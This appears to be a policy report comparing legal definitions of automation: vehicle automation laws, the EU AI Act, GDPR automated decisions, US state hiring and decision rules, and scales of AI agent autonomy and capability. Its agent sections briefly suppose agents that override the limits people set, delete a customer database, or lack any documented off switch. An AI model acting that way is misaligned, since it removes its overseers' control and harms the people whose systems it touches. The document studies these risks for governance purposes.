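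The public learns much less than NHTSA does, because a company may ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened. Electrek found that Tesla had withheld the description in 99.9 percent of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none.

### Britain asks whether anyone has to watch

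Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses its own test instead of levels. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". This puts the boundary roughly where J3016 puts it, between Levels 2 and 3, but a maker's claim that its vehicle is above that boundary is not enough. The maker must have designed the vehicle to travel autonomously, the vehicle must be able to do so safely and legally, and the government must authorize it.

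Authorization changes who is responsible. Suppose a car drives through a red light while its owner reads a newspaper. If the car has only a driver-assistance feature, the owner has committed an offense. If it has an authorized self-driving feature and the feature is on, the owner is the "user-in-charge", who generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives. The regulator can instead fine the company behind the feature or suspend the authorization. If the car asks the owner to take over, the owner becomes responsible again after a set period. Under an earlier law from 2018, the insurer compensates anyone the car injures while driving itself and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

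A driver who falls asleep in a Level 2 car is still liable, because the immunity depends on authorization. The definition refers to whether somebody *is* monitoring, so the car does, in a sense, travel autonomously while the driver sleeps.

A manufacturer can still avoid the Act's duties for self-driving cars by telling its customers to watch the road and never applying for authorization. Its customers will then answer for the car's traffic offenses. The Act makes this less attractive, because it is an offense to use certain reserved terms for an unauthorized vehicle or to market one in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. California needed years of litigation to establish something similar. The British government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how firmly it will enforce these restrictions.

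### Germany's two categories

German law also avoids numbered levels, but it divides automation above Level 2 into two categories. A 2017 amendment to the Road Traffic Act allowed the first, "highly or fully automated" driving, which roughly matches Level 3. The person at the wheel still counts as the driver and may turn away from the traffic, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the system meets the law's conditions, including that it can detect when the driver is needed.

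A second amendment, in 2021, created a separate category of "autonomous" driving for vehicles that need no driver within an approved operating area. A human "technical supervisor" must be available to switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a maneuver when it gets stuck, but does not have to watch it all the time. A company testing a system still in development needs a separate permit, a requirement that would have made Uber's argument about its unfinished cars hard to sustain.

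In Germany, a car's level of automation has little effect on whether an injured person can claim compensation. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injuries whether or not anyone was at fault and whether or not the car is automated. Automation mainly raises the limit on that liability, from €5 million to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident. A manufacturer that understates its system's level may avoid some duties, but the victim can still claim from the keeper. Other legislators could copy this arrangement to limit the harm a wrong classification does to victims.

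### Giving Level 2 duties of its own

Nearly all these laws impose special duties only above Level 2. The United Nations vehicle regulations, which many countries outside North America apply, also cover Level 2. Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers a Level 3 system that keeps a car in its lane on highways. Regulation 171, from 2024, covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems. It requires the car to check that the driver is paying attention and to issue warnings if not, and it forbids manufacturers to mislead customers about a system's abilities or its level of automation. A third regulation, on automated driving systems in general, was due for a vote in June 2026.

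Regulation 171 deals with a weakness in J3016, whose levels take no account of how people use a feature. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, reports often seeing Tesla drivers on their phones or tricking the system that monitors them. Even when many drivers stop watching a Level 2 feature, it is safer to leave it at that level and make the manufacturer responsible for keeping drivers attentive, with tests on real customers to see whether its methods work. Moving the feature to Level 3 would excuse inattentive drivers from watching a system that still depends on them.

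Outsiders can't easily judge such tests if the results are secret. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two fatal American crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its crash reports, and the file on the system's approval in the Netherlands is also sealed.

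## Defining AI systems and automated decisions in civilian law

When a bank's software scores a loan applicant or an employer's software ranks résumés, an employee usually has some part in the outcome. The size of that part barely affects whether the European Union's AI Act covers the software, but it can determine whether data-protection law and several American laws do.

### How little autonomy the AI Act requires

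Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A system can meet this definition whether or not it adapts after deployment.

The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" comes from the 2019 definition of AI by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD put it in a separate sentence about how AI systems differ from one another. European legislators moved it into the main definition, where it looks like a condition that a system has to meet. But the phrase sets no minimum level, so on its own the condition could mean almost anything.

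The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) set a very low minimum for autonomy. In the Commission's view, a system has enough autonomy if it can generate an output that no human has "explicitly and exactly specified", even if a person types in every input and checks every result. The condition excludes only systems that work "solely with full manual human involvement and intervention". The Commission approved a first version of the guidelines on February 6, 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and adopted the final text in July. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

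A program that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor therefore meets the definition, although it would be at about Level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. A literal reading might even include a pocket calculator, because the person who types in the sum doesn't specify the answer.

### Inference and intended purpose

The calculator falls outside the Act because it doesn't infer anything. The European Commission calls inference an indispensable condition and uses it to exclude software that only follows rules people wrote. It gives four groups of excluded systems:

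- programs that speed up established methods of mathematical optimization, such as those that approximate parts of a weather simulation
- basic data processing, such as a database search for everyone who bought a product last month
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that evaluates positions by fixed rules
- simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast

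The definition excludes the chess program, which chooses every move without help, but covers a résumé ranker trained on past hiring data, even if a recruiter reviews every suggestion.

Inference is not a very clean test either. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, yet the kind of chess program it excludes works by searching through possible moves. The Commission also excludes any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Taken literally, this exclusion would exempt an expensive hiring model from the Act because it predicts no better than a simple average.

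The Commission expects the "vast majority" of systems that meet the Act's definition of AI to face no requirements under it. The heaviest continuing duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Many systems are high-risk because their *intended purpose*, the use the provider intends for them, falls in a sensitive area listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit or education. A ranking program is high-risk if its provider sells it for sorting job applicants, but not if it is sold for sorting holiday photos.

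Human involvement matters a little at this second stage. A system in a listed area can avoid the high-risk class if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so it would be of little use to the maker of a résumé ranker.

The Act's military exclusion also depends on purpose. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, however autonomous they are. A European army could use target-recommendation software like Habsora without any duties under the Act, while a company that sold similar pattern-matching software to a bank might have many.

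A strength of the low threshold is that an employer can't leave the Act's scope by adding a person to the process. Its weakness is that much then depends on the purpose the provider declares, as a carmaker declares its level under J3016. Declaring a purpose is harder for general-purpose systems such as AI agents. There is also little experience to judge by, since EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the Act's implementation, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

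### When a credit score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a much narrower rule on automation. It gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, the rule has three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must be based *solely* on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

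The word "solely" narrows the rule most, and *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, explains that it had long worried lawyers. If a bank clerk glances at an automated refusal and presses "confirm", the bank can argue that the decision wasn't solely automated, and the applicant can't know how long the clerk looked.

The Court of Justice first ruled on the article's scope in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks, which decide whether to lend. SCHUFA could therefore argue that it made no decision, and the bank could argue that its decision wasn't solely automated.

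The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when granting or refusing credit (quoted by Michalsons, a South African law firm). It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement at the bank didn't matter because the humans were following the scores. The judges also worried that under a narrower reading, neither company would have to explain the score.

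This makes the test depend on how the bank acts rather than on how it formally assigns roles. If legislators applied the same reasoning to weapons, an officer's approval would no longer keep Habsora out of scope when the officer approved nearly everything the software suggested.

But "strongly" is a matter of degree, and the court set no percentage. A score that counts for a third of a lending decision might well fall outside the rule. The agency's legal position depends on what its customers do with the score, which it may not know. And a high rate of agreement between scores and lending decisions doesn't prove that loan officers follow the score without thinking, because a careful officer who examines every file will usually agree with an accurate score.

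The court sent the case back to Wiesbaden for German judges to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

### New York City lets employers weigh the factors

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making, wording intended to include software that helps a person decide. Employers that use such a tool must pay for an independent audit of race and sex bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants.

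"Substantially assist" sounds broad, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reduced it to three situations in its 2023 rules. The employer must do one of the following with the tool's score, ranking or other simplified output:

1. Rely on it alone.
2. Give it more weight than any other single factor.
3. Use it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human's judgment.

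If an employer gives a résumé score 40 percent of the weight and an interview 30 percent, the law applies. If the employer changes both figures to 35 percent, the second condition no longer holds, although the software is the same and applicants would notice no difference. The employer makes this assessment itself, and the law provides no formal way to challenge it.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by researchers at Cornell University, looked for evidence of how employers responded. The researchers trained 155 students to search as job seekers would. From late October to early November 2023, about four months after the law took effect, the students checked the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found few of the required documents:

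| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York City job openings | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without such openings at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| **All** | **391** | **18** | **13** |

These figures don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, or may have decided that their tools were out of scope. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers used the term "null compliance" for this problem, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are violating the law.

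The sample also provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants, because the researchers drew it mostly from organizations that hire Cornell graduates. When they and Consumer Reports emailed the employers, only 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered.

The published audits may also overrepresent favorable results. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the study were below 0.8. In a companion study, however, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market fail this test and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them.

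A later search found similarly few audit reports. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all they could find up to November 2024. The 44 reports covered about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These violations are only potential, but they suggest that at least some of the employers that were silent in the Cornell study were not complying.

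The city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). This is partly because of the definition, since an official who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether one was required without learning how the company weighs its hiring factors. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*), but better inspections won't change what counts as substantial assistance.

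### How California replaced "facilitate" with "replace"

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) began with a broad definition and narrowed it under pressure. Its July 2024 *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* defined automated decision-making technology as anything that processes personal information and uses computation to execute a decision, replace human decision-making or "substantially facilitate" it. The last phrase could cover a score that a human used as a key factor.

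Businesses objected, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. In May 2025 the agency changed "substantially facilitate" to "substantially replace", which it defined as using the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement". The board adopted the rules that July, and businesses must comply with the requirements for automated decisions from January 1, 2027.

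The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency wanted to focus on the higher-risk uses, simplify compliance and align with other jurisdictions. It estimated that 5,233 firms, or 10 percent, would have to follow the rules on automated decisions. The 10 percent is evidently a share of the 52,326 businesses that the CPPA's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* counts as affected by the whole package.

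The estimate is rough, since the agency based it on its own "knowledge and expertise". It also reflects other changes in the same revision, where the agency removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from the list of significant decisions and said that advertising doesn't count as one.

The cost figures don't show how much the change from "facilitate" to "replace" saved. The agency's ten-year cost estimate for the whole package fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion, but much of the package concerns cybersecurity audits, which the agency also made lighter and partly moved into the baseline. The rules on automated decisions account for only about $448 million of the final total.

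Consumer Reports (2025) complained that the new definition "leaves many Californians unprotected". That is true for people whose applications a trained employee reviews with the help of a score. The agency can reply that the definition still covers decisions nobody reviews, and it said it might revisit the definition later.

### Colorado's test of influence

Colorado, by contrast, has replaced its 2024 law on "high-risk" AI with a narrower one. The 2024 law never took effect. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it, and on April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

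The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops many of the old duties, including impact assessments, but its scope is still wide. It covers automated technology that people use to "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a school place or a loan, even if the technology's output is only a recommendation. The law excludes some tools by name, including antivirus programs, calculators and databases.

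A technology materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. How much more than trivial the output must be is still in dispute. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reported in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that the Colorado attorney general's office requested comment on a low and a high threshold in August 2026. The office issued an interim draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26.

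For that hearing, the US Chamber of Commerce asked the office to narrow a presumption of material influence in the draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) also complained that businesses would receive the final rules only shortly before the law took effect. That objection is fair, because a company can't plan for January if it doesn't know in October whether its résumé ranker counts as a trivial factor.

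Colorado's law makes human review a duty for companies whose software it already covers. A person who gets an unfavorable result can ask for a "meaningful human review" and reconsideration. The company must also give a plain explanation within 30 days. Hiring a reviewer therefore helps the company comply, but doesn't exempt its software from the law.

The California and Colorado rules start on the same day, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes them as having "vastly different thresholds". A company with applicants in both states may have to explain a score to applicants in one state but not in the other.

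### Reviewers who only approve

The table below compares how the laws treat a single tool, an employer's machine-learning software that scores every applicant. Each row describes what the employer's staff do with the score. The answers are unofficial readings and assume that the employer is otherwise subject to each law.

| What the staff do | EU AI Act | GDPR Article 22 | New York City | California | Colorado |
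|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks, and the software rejects low scorers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A recruiter approves each rejection without reading the application | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A trained recruiter reads everything and can overrule the score, but gives it the most weight | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same recruiter treats the score as one of five equal factors | Yes | Probably not | No | No | Probably |

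The recruiter in the second row is a nominal reviewer, a person who is present while the software makes the decision. Someone who spends three seconds on each file can approve more than a thousand rejections in an hour. If a law exempts any decision with some human involvement, a company can get all of those rejections exempted by paying one person for an hour's work.

California's final wording closes this loophole on paper. In the text that the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes, a reviewer counts as human involvement only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The recruiter who reads nothing fails the second requirement, so the rule still covers the software. National Law Review points out that a business with sufficient human involvement, by contrast, avoids the compliance work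 altogether.

The second row is hard to tell from the third because both recruiters have the same job title and the same button, and both put their names on the decision. The employer knows more than any regulator about what the recruiters do, but it saves money if the rule does not apply. Authority can also be nominal. A recruiter who has to write a page of reasons for overruling the software, and none for agreeing with it, may be free to disagree but never do so.

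A regulator could ask how often reviewers overrule the software, but as with the bank in the SCHUFA case, a low number may only mean that the software is good. A better test would be to add deliberately wrong scores to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. None of these five laws requires that test for a system to fall outside its scope.

Colorado's wording avoids most of the problem because the law applies if the score had more than a trivial influence on the result, so an official doesn't need to know how much thought the recruiter gave the decision. The law therefore also covers the conscientious recruiter in the third row, and probably the one in the fourth, whose applicants may need less protection. This broad coverage seems reasonable when the duties are a notice, an explanation and a second look, but it would be much too broad if the law banned the software outright.

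A drafter who wants to exempt genuine human decisions could combine the two approaches. The scope clause would cover any tool that materially influences a decision, and an employer whose reviewers met California's three requirements would have lighter duties. That employer would have to keep records showing that its reviewers met the requirements, so an inspector could tell whether the law applied to an employer that had posted nothing.

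## Comparing definitions and scales for AI agents

Whether a law on automated decisions covers a system depends partly on how much a person contributed to a single output. That test suits a résumé ranker, which produces a score for somebody to use. It is harder to apply to a long chain of actions, such as those of a coding agent that receives a bug report and may read fifty files, change six of them and run the tests before anyone looks at its work. Researchers have therefore tried to define agents separately and to grade how much they do alone.

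### What counts as an agent

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook counts as an agent anything that people can regard as sensing its surroundings and acting on them, a definition broad enough to include a thermostat. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares this definition with six later ones from computer science, most of them narrower. One of these, by Shavit and colleagues, excludes thermostats because it covers only systems that keep taking actions toward a goal over an extended period "without their behavior having been specified in advance".

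*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as software that can create "context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", meaning environments that don't always respond the same way. A chatbot that drafts a travel itinerary arguably qualifies, because the definition requires a system to make plans but not to carry them out.

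*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) uses a more practical test. An agentic system must be publicly available, be interactive, work in several steps, and call tools or execute actions. Twenty-two systems passed. The test excludes chatbots that only answer questions and agents that a company uses only internally. The second exclusion makes sense for researchers, who can't study hidden systems, but it would leave a large gap in a law.

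These definitions also differ on what autonomy is. Under ISO/IEC 22989, a coding agent that fixes the bug it was given isn't autonomous, because it can't change its own goal. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, reports that some scholars follow Russell and Norvig, who say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations. In that sense autonomy is about learning, so a company could remove every human approval from an agent without making it more autonomous.

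### Agency as a matter of degree

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wrote before most of today's agents existed and chose not to draw a line. They treat agency as a matter of degree, which increases with four characteristics:

- *Underspecification*: the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- *Directness of impact*: its actions affect the world with no human in between.
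- *Goal-directedness*: it acts as if its makers had built it to achieve a measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning*: its decisions depend on one another, or it makes predictions far ahead.

A person writing a literature review with a search engine, for example, has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the text, while a more agentic system could produce the review given only the topic.

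Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, which they associate mainly with directness of impact. They call many factory robots autonomous but not agentic. These robots run for long periods without an operator, but they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making.

The four characteristics help to explain why a coding agent worries people more than a welding robot does, but they don't supply the threshold that a scope clause needs. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a public catalog, based a decision procedure on them and listed 67 systems. The last step of the procedure allowed it to add systems that did not strictly fit. This discretion is harmless in a catalog, but a regulator who used it could expect lawsuits.

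### Four dimensions instead of one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

- *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction. At A.2 the principal (whoever the agent works for) must be ready to take control at any time. At A.3 the agent does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it needs no oversight at all.
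- *Efficacy* combines how much the agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters. The same intermediate power scores E.2 in a simulation, E.3 if the agent can act only through people, and E.4 in the physical world.
- *Goal complexity* rises from one simple goal to many subgoals that the agent must balance and put in order. At the top, the agent can generate goals of its own.
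- *Generality* rises from a single task, such as one game, to everything a human mind can do.

They apply the scales to four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

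AlphaGo can only play Go, but it gets the same autonomy score as a model that can operate a computer. The other three columns show the difference between them, which is a good reason to use a profile instead of a single number. However, a profile is as awkward to turn into a legal threshold as the three ratings that ALFUS gives robots.

The efficacy scale also fits software badly. In a "mediated" environment, an agent acts only through people, while a "physical" environment contains tangible objects. A coding agent that deletes a customer database fits neither category, because it acts without a person in between and touches no object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude mostly in the mediated category but note that it can act more directly by calling other programs. They describe the scale as initial guidance that needs refinement. Direct action on live computer systems seems the most urgent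 addition, because most agents are built for it.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade autonomy alone. They define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement, and name each level after the user's role:

1. *Operator.* The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
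2. *Collaborator.* Both plan and do the work. The user can edit what the agent has done or take over at any time.
3. *Consultant.* The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may not be able to take over.
4. *Approver.* The agent turns to the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential action.
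5. *Observer.* The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch, but nothing else.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single agent that keeps the same model and tools at every level. A user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI. At Level 1 it suggests search terms while the user does the research, and at Level 5 it delivers a finished report. Developers can therefore choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. An agent with limited capability can also be highly autonomous, since one whose only tool is a calculator could run unattended all day.

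On this scale, a user can be another AI agent. If a second agent approves everything a coding agent does, the coding agent can be at Level 4 even though no human ever looks at its work. This definition is sensible for engineers who design teams of agents, but a law that used the scale to guarantee human control would have to specify a *human* user. Even then, the user might approve actions without checking them, like the recruiter who reads nothing. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem at Level 4.

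### Who controls the program

Mitchell and colleagues look at the software instead of the user. Their scale has five steps:

- *Simple processor*: the model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
- *Router*: the output determines which of several prepared paths the program follows.
- *Tool call*: the output determines which function runs and with what inputs.
- *Multi-step agent*: the output also determines whether the program continues and what it does next.
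- *Fully autonomous agent*: the model writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, the last level on their scale, because they found many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit. They reviewed 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. An early mistake can spread through every later step of a task. Up to the fourth level, developers decide which functions exist, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can open security holes that no developer foresaw, and might override the limits people have set.

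They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

Supporters of fully autonomous systems reply that these systems could help us understand human intelligence or compensate for human error, and that artificial general intelligence could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even a general intelligence should remain under some human control.

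That answer is reasonable, but it doesn't justify drawing the line at writing code. The missile alarm is a good argument for requiring a person to decide before any irreversible act, but a program can launch a missile without writing code, by calling a function its developers wrote. The claim of no clear benefit also looks wrong for coding agents, which are useful largely because they write and run code.

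How much the proposal would prohibit depends on which of its two definitions of a fully autonomous agent one uses. In their introduction, Mitchell and colleagues describe fully autonomous agents as those that can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". Under their scale, an agent need only write and execute new code. A coding agent confined to a test environment meets the scale's definition but arguably not the introduction's.

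### One coding agent on four scales

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands through a terminal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that command-line agents require explicit confirmation for sensitive operations of this kind. Suppose a programmer asks such an agent to fix a bug, first with the confirmations on and then with them off. The placements of these two cases below are unofficial readings of each scale.

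| Scale | Confirmations on | Confirmations off |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | High on three characteristics, low on directness of impact | High on all four |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (autonomy only) | A.2 or A.3 | A.4 |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 2 or 3 | Level 4, or Level 5 if the programmer can only stop it |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous |

With the confirmations on, the agent could fall at Level 2 or Level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale. It does most of the planning, which suggests Level 3, but the programmer can edit the same files at any time, which suggests Level 2. Feng and colleagues give GitHub's Copilot agent as an example of Level 3 and Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, as an example of Level 4.

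The two scales differ most over the confirmations, which greatly affect an agent's rating on Feng and colleagues' scale but not on Mitchell and colleagues'. They also differ in the opposite case, where the programmer leaves the agent unattended but limits it to ten functions that developers wrote in advance. The agent then drops to "multi-step agent" on Mitchell and colleagues' scale but stays at Level 4 or 5 on Feng and colleagues'.

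The two scales rate agents differently because each is based on a different risk. An agent that writes its own code may act in ways nobody foresaw, and the actions of an unattended agent may go unnoticed. A drafter has to know which of these risks the rule is meant to prevent before using either scale.

### What the AI Agent Index counted

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates for the latest edition of the index and included 30. An agent had to meet four agency criteria as of December 31, 2025:

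- *Autonomy*: it makes consequential decisions without continuous input from its user, with at least "intermediate" autonomy.
- *Goal complexity*: it can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself in pursuit of a high-level goal.
- *Environmental interaction*: it can choose its tools and has write access to a computer.
- *Generality*: it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

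It also had to show impact in at least one of three ways: enough public interest, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer on certain lists of leading AI companies. Finally, it had to be publicly available, usable without engineering skills, and general-purpose in practice.

Under the last condition, the index included Claude Code because it can do general tasks by writing code, but excluded GitHub Copilot as a coding-only tool. This condition suits an index of products with the broadest impact. A safety rule with the same condition would cover too few systems, because a coding-only agent can also delete a company's files.

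Staufer and colleagues rated autonomy on the scale with five user roles:

| Type of agent | Number | Usual levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1–3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4–5 |
| Enterprise agents, while someone is setting them up | 13 | 1–2 |
| Enterprise agents, once deployed | The same 13 | 3–5 |

The levels vary widely even within one product. A chat application may be at Level 1 in ordinary conversation and anywhere from Level 3 to 5 when it carries out long research. An enterprise agent may do little without its user during setup, then run without anyone involved whenever an email arrives. The researchers rated what the products allow rather than how customers use them, and they relied on public documents, websites and demonstrations without testing the agents' behavior.

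HubSpot's Breeze agents, which automate business tasks, reach Level 5 once deployed. They are also among four autonomous products that the researchers found no documented way to stop. Level 5, the highest level, requires an emergency off switch, so an agent that really had none would fall outside the scale.

The index also shows how hard it is to translate between scales. Its minimum level of autonomy is Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3, which Staufer and colleagues equate with Level 2, the collaborator. But an A.3 agent does most of the work and asks for input on critical decisions, which sounds more like Level 3. An agent that shares the work equally with its user would meet a Level 2 minimum but perhaps not an A.3 minimum. Kevin Feng co-wrote both the five-level scale and the index, so unfamiliarity with the scale can't explain the apparent mismatch.

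"Fully autonomous" is the least reliable label. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, reports that fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation. Yet browser agents on public sale are rated up to Level 5 in the index, and an ordinary coding agent reaches the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. The compendium's claim makes sense if full autonomy means performing *all* tasks without oversight, as at A.5. A ban on fully autonomous agents that used this definition would cover nothing today, as would a ban based on Britain's 2017 definition of autonomous weapons. But a ban based on the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale would cover tools that programmers use every day.

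### Time horizons and what they leave out

None of these scales measures how hard a task an agent can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Their average successful time becomes the length of each task.
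2. An AI agent attempts every task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. In a simple form, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^(b log t − a)), where t is the human time and a and b are numbers fitted to the results.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is one half, which is where b log t equals a.

In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Six months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results for public models. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The original plot had shown horizons doubling every four months, and some capabilities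 are still improving exponentially. Results were weaker on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ from each other, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of ten hours could then be anywhere from about four to 23 hours.

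The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A law that set its threshold at a fixed number of hours would therefore be hard to apply fairly to systems near that threshold.

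The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a human. METR rejects the common reading that they measure how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, and the horizon is set at a 50 percent chance of success, which is far too low for most people to leave an agent unsupervised.

METR's time-horizon test doesn't measure whether an agent needs permission to act. METR gives the agent a task and lets it work until it finishes or reaches a limit, but in a product the same model may have to ask before it edits a file. Suppose one model has a very long time horizon but needs a programmer to confirm every command, while a much weaker model pays incoming invoices automatically. The first is far more capable, but the second has more *granted autonomy*, meaning freedom to act without asking. Capability indicates what could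 happen if the programmer turned the confirmations off, while granted autonomy indicates whether anyone has a chance to intervene now.

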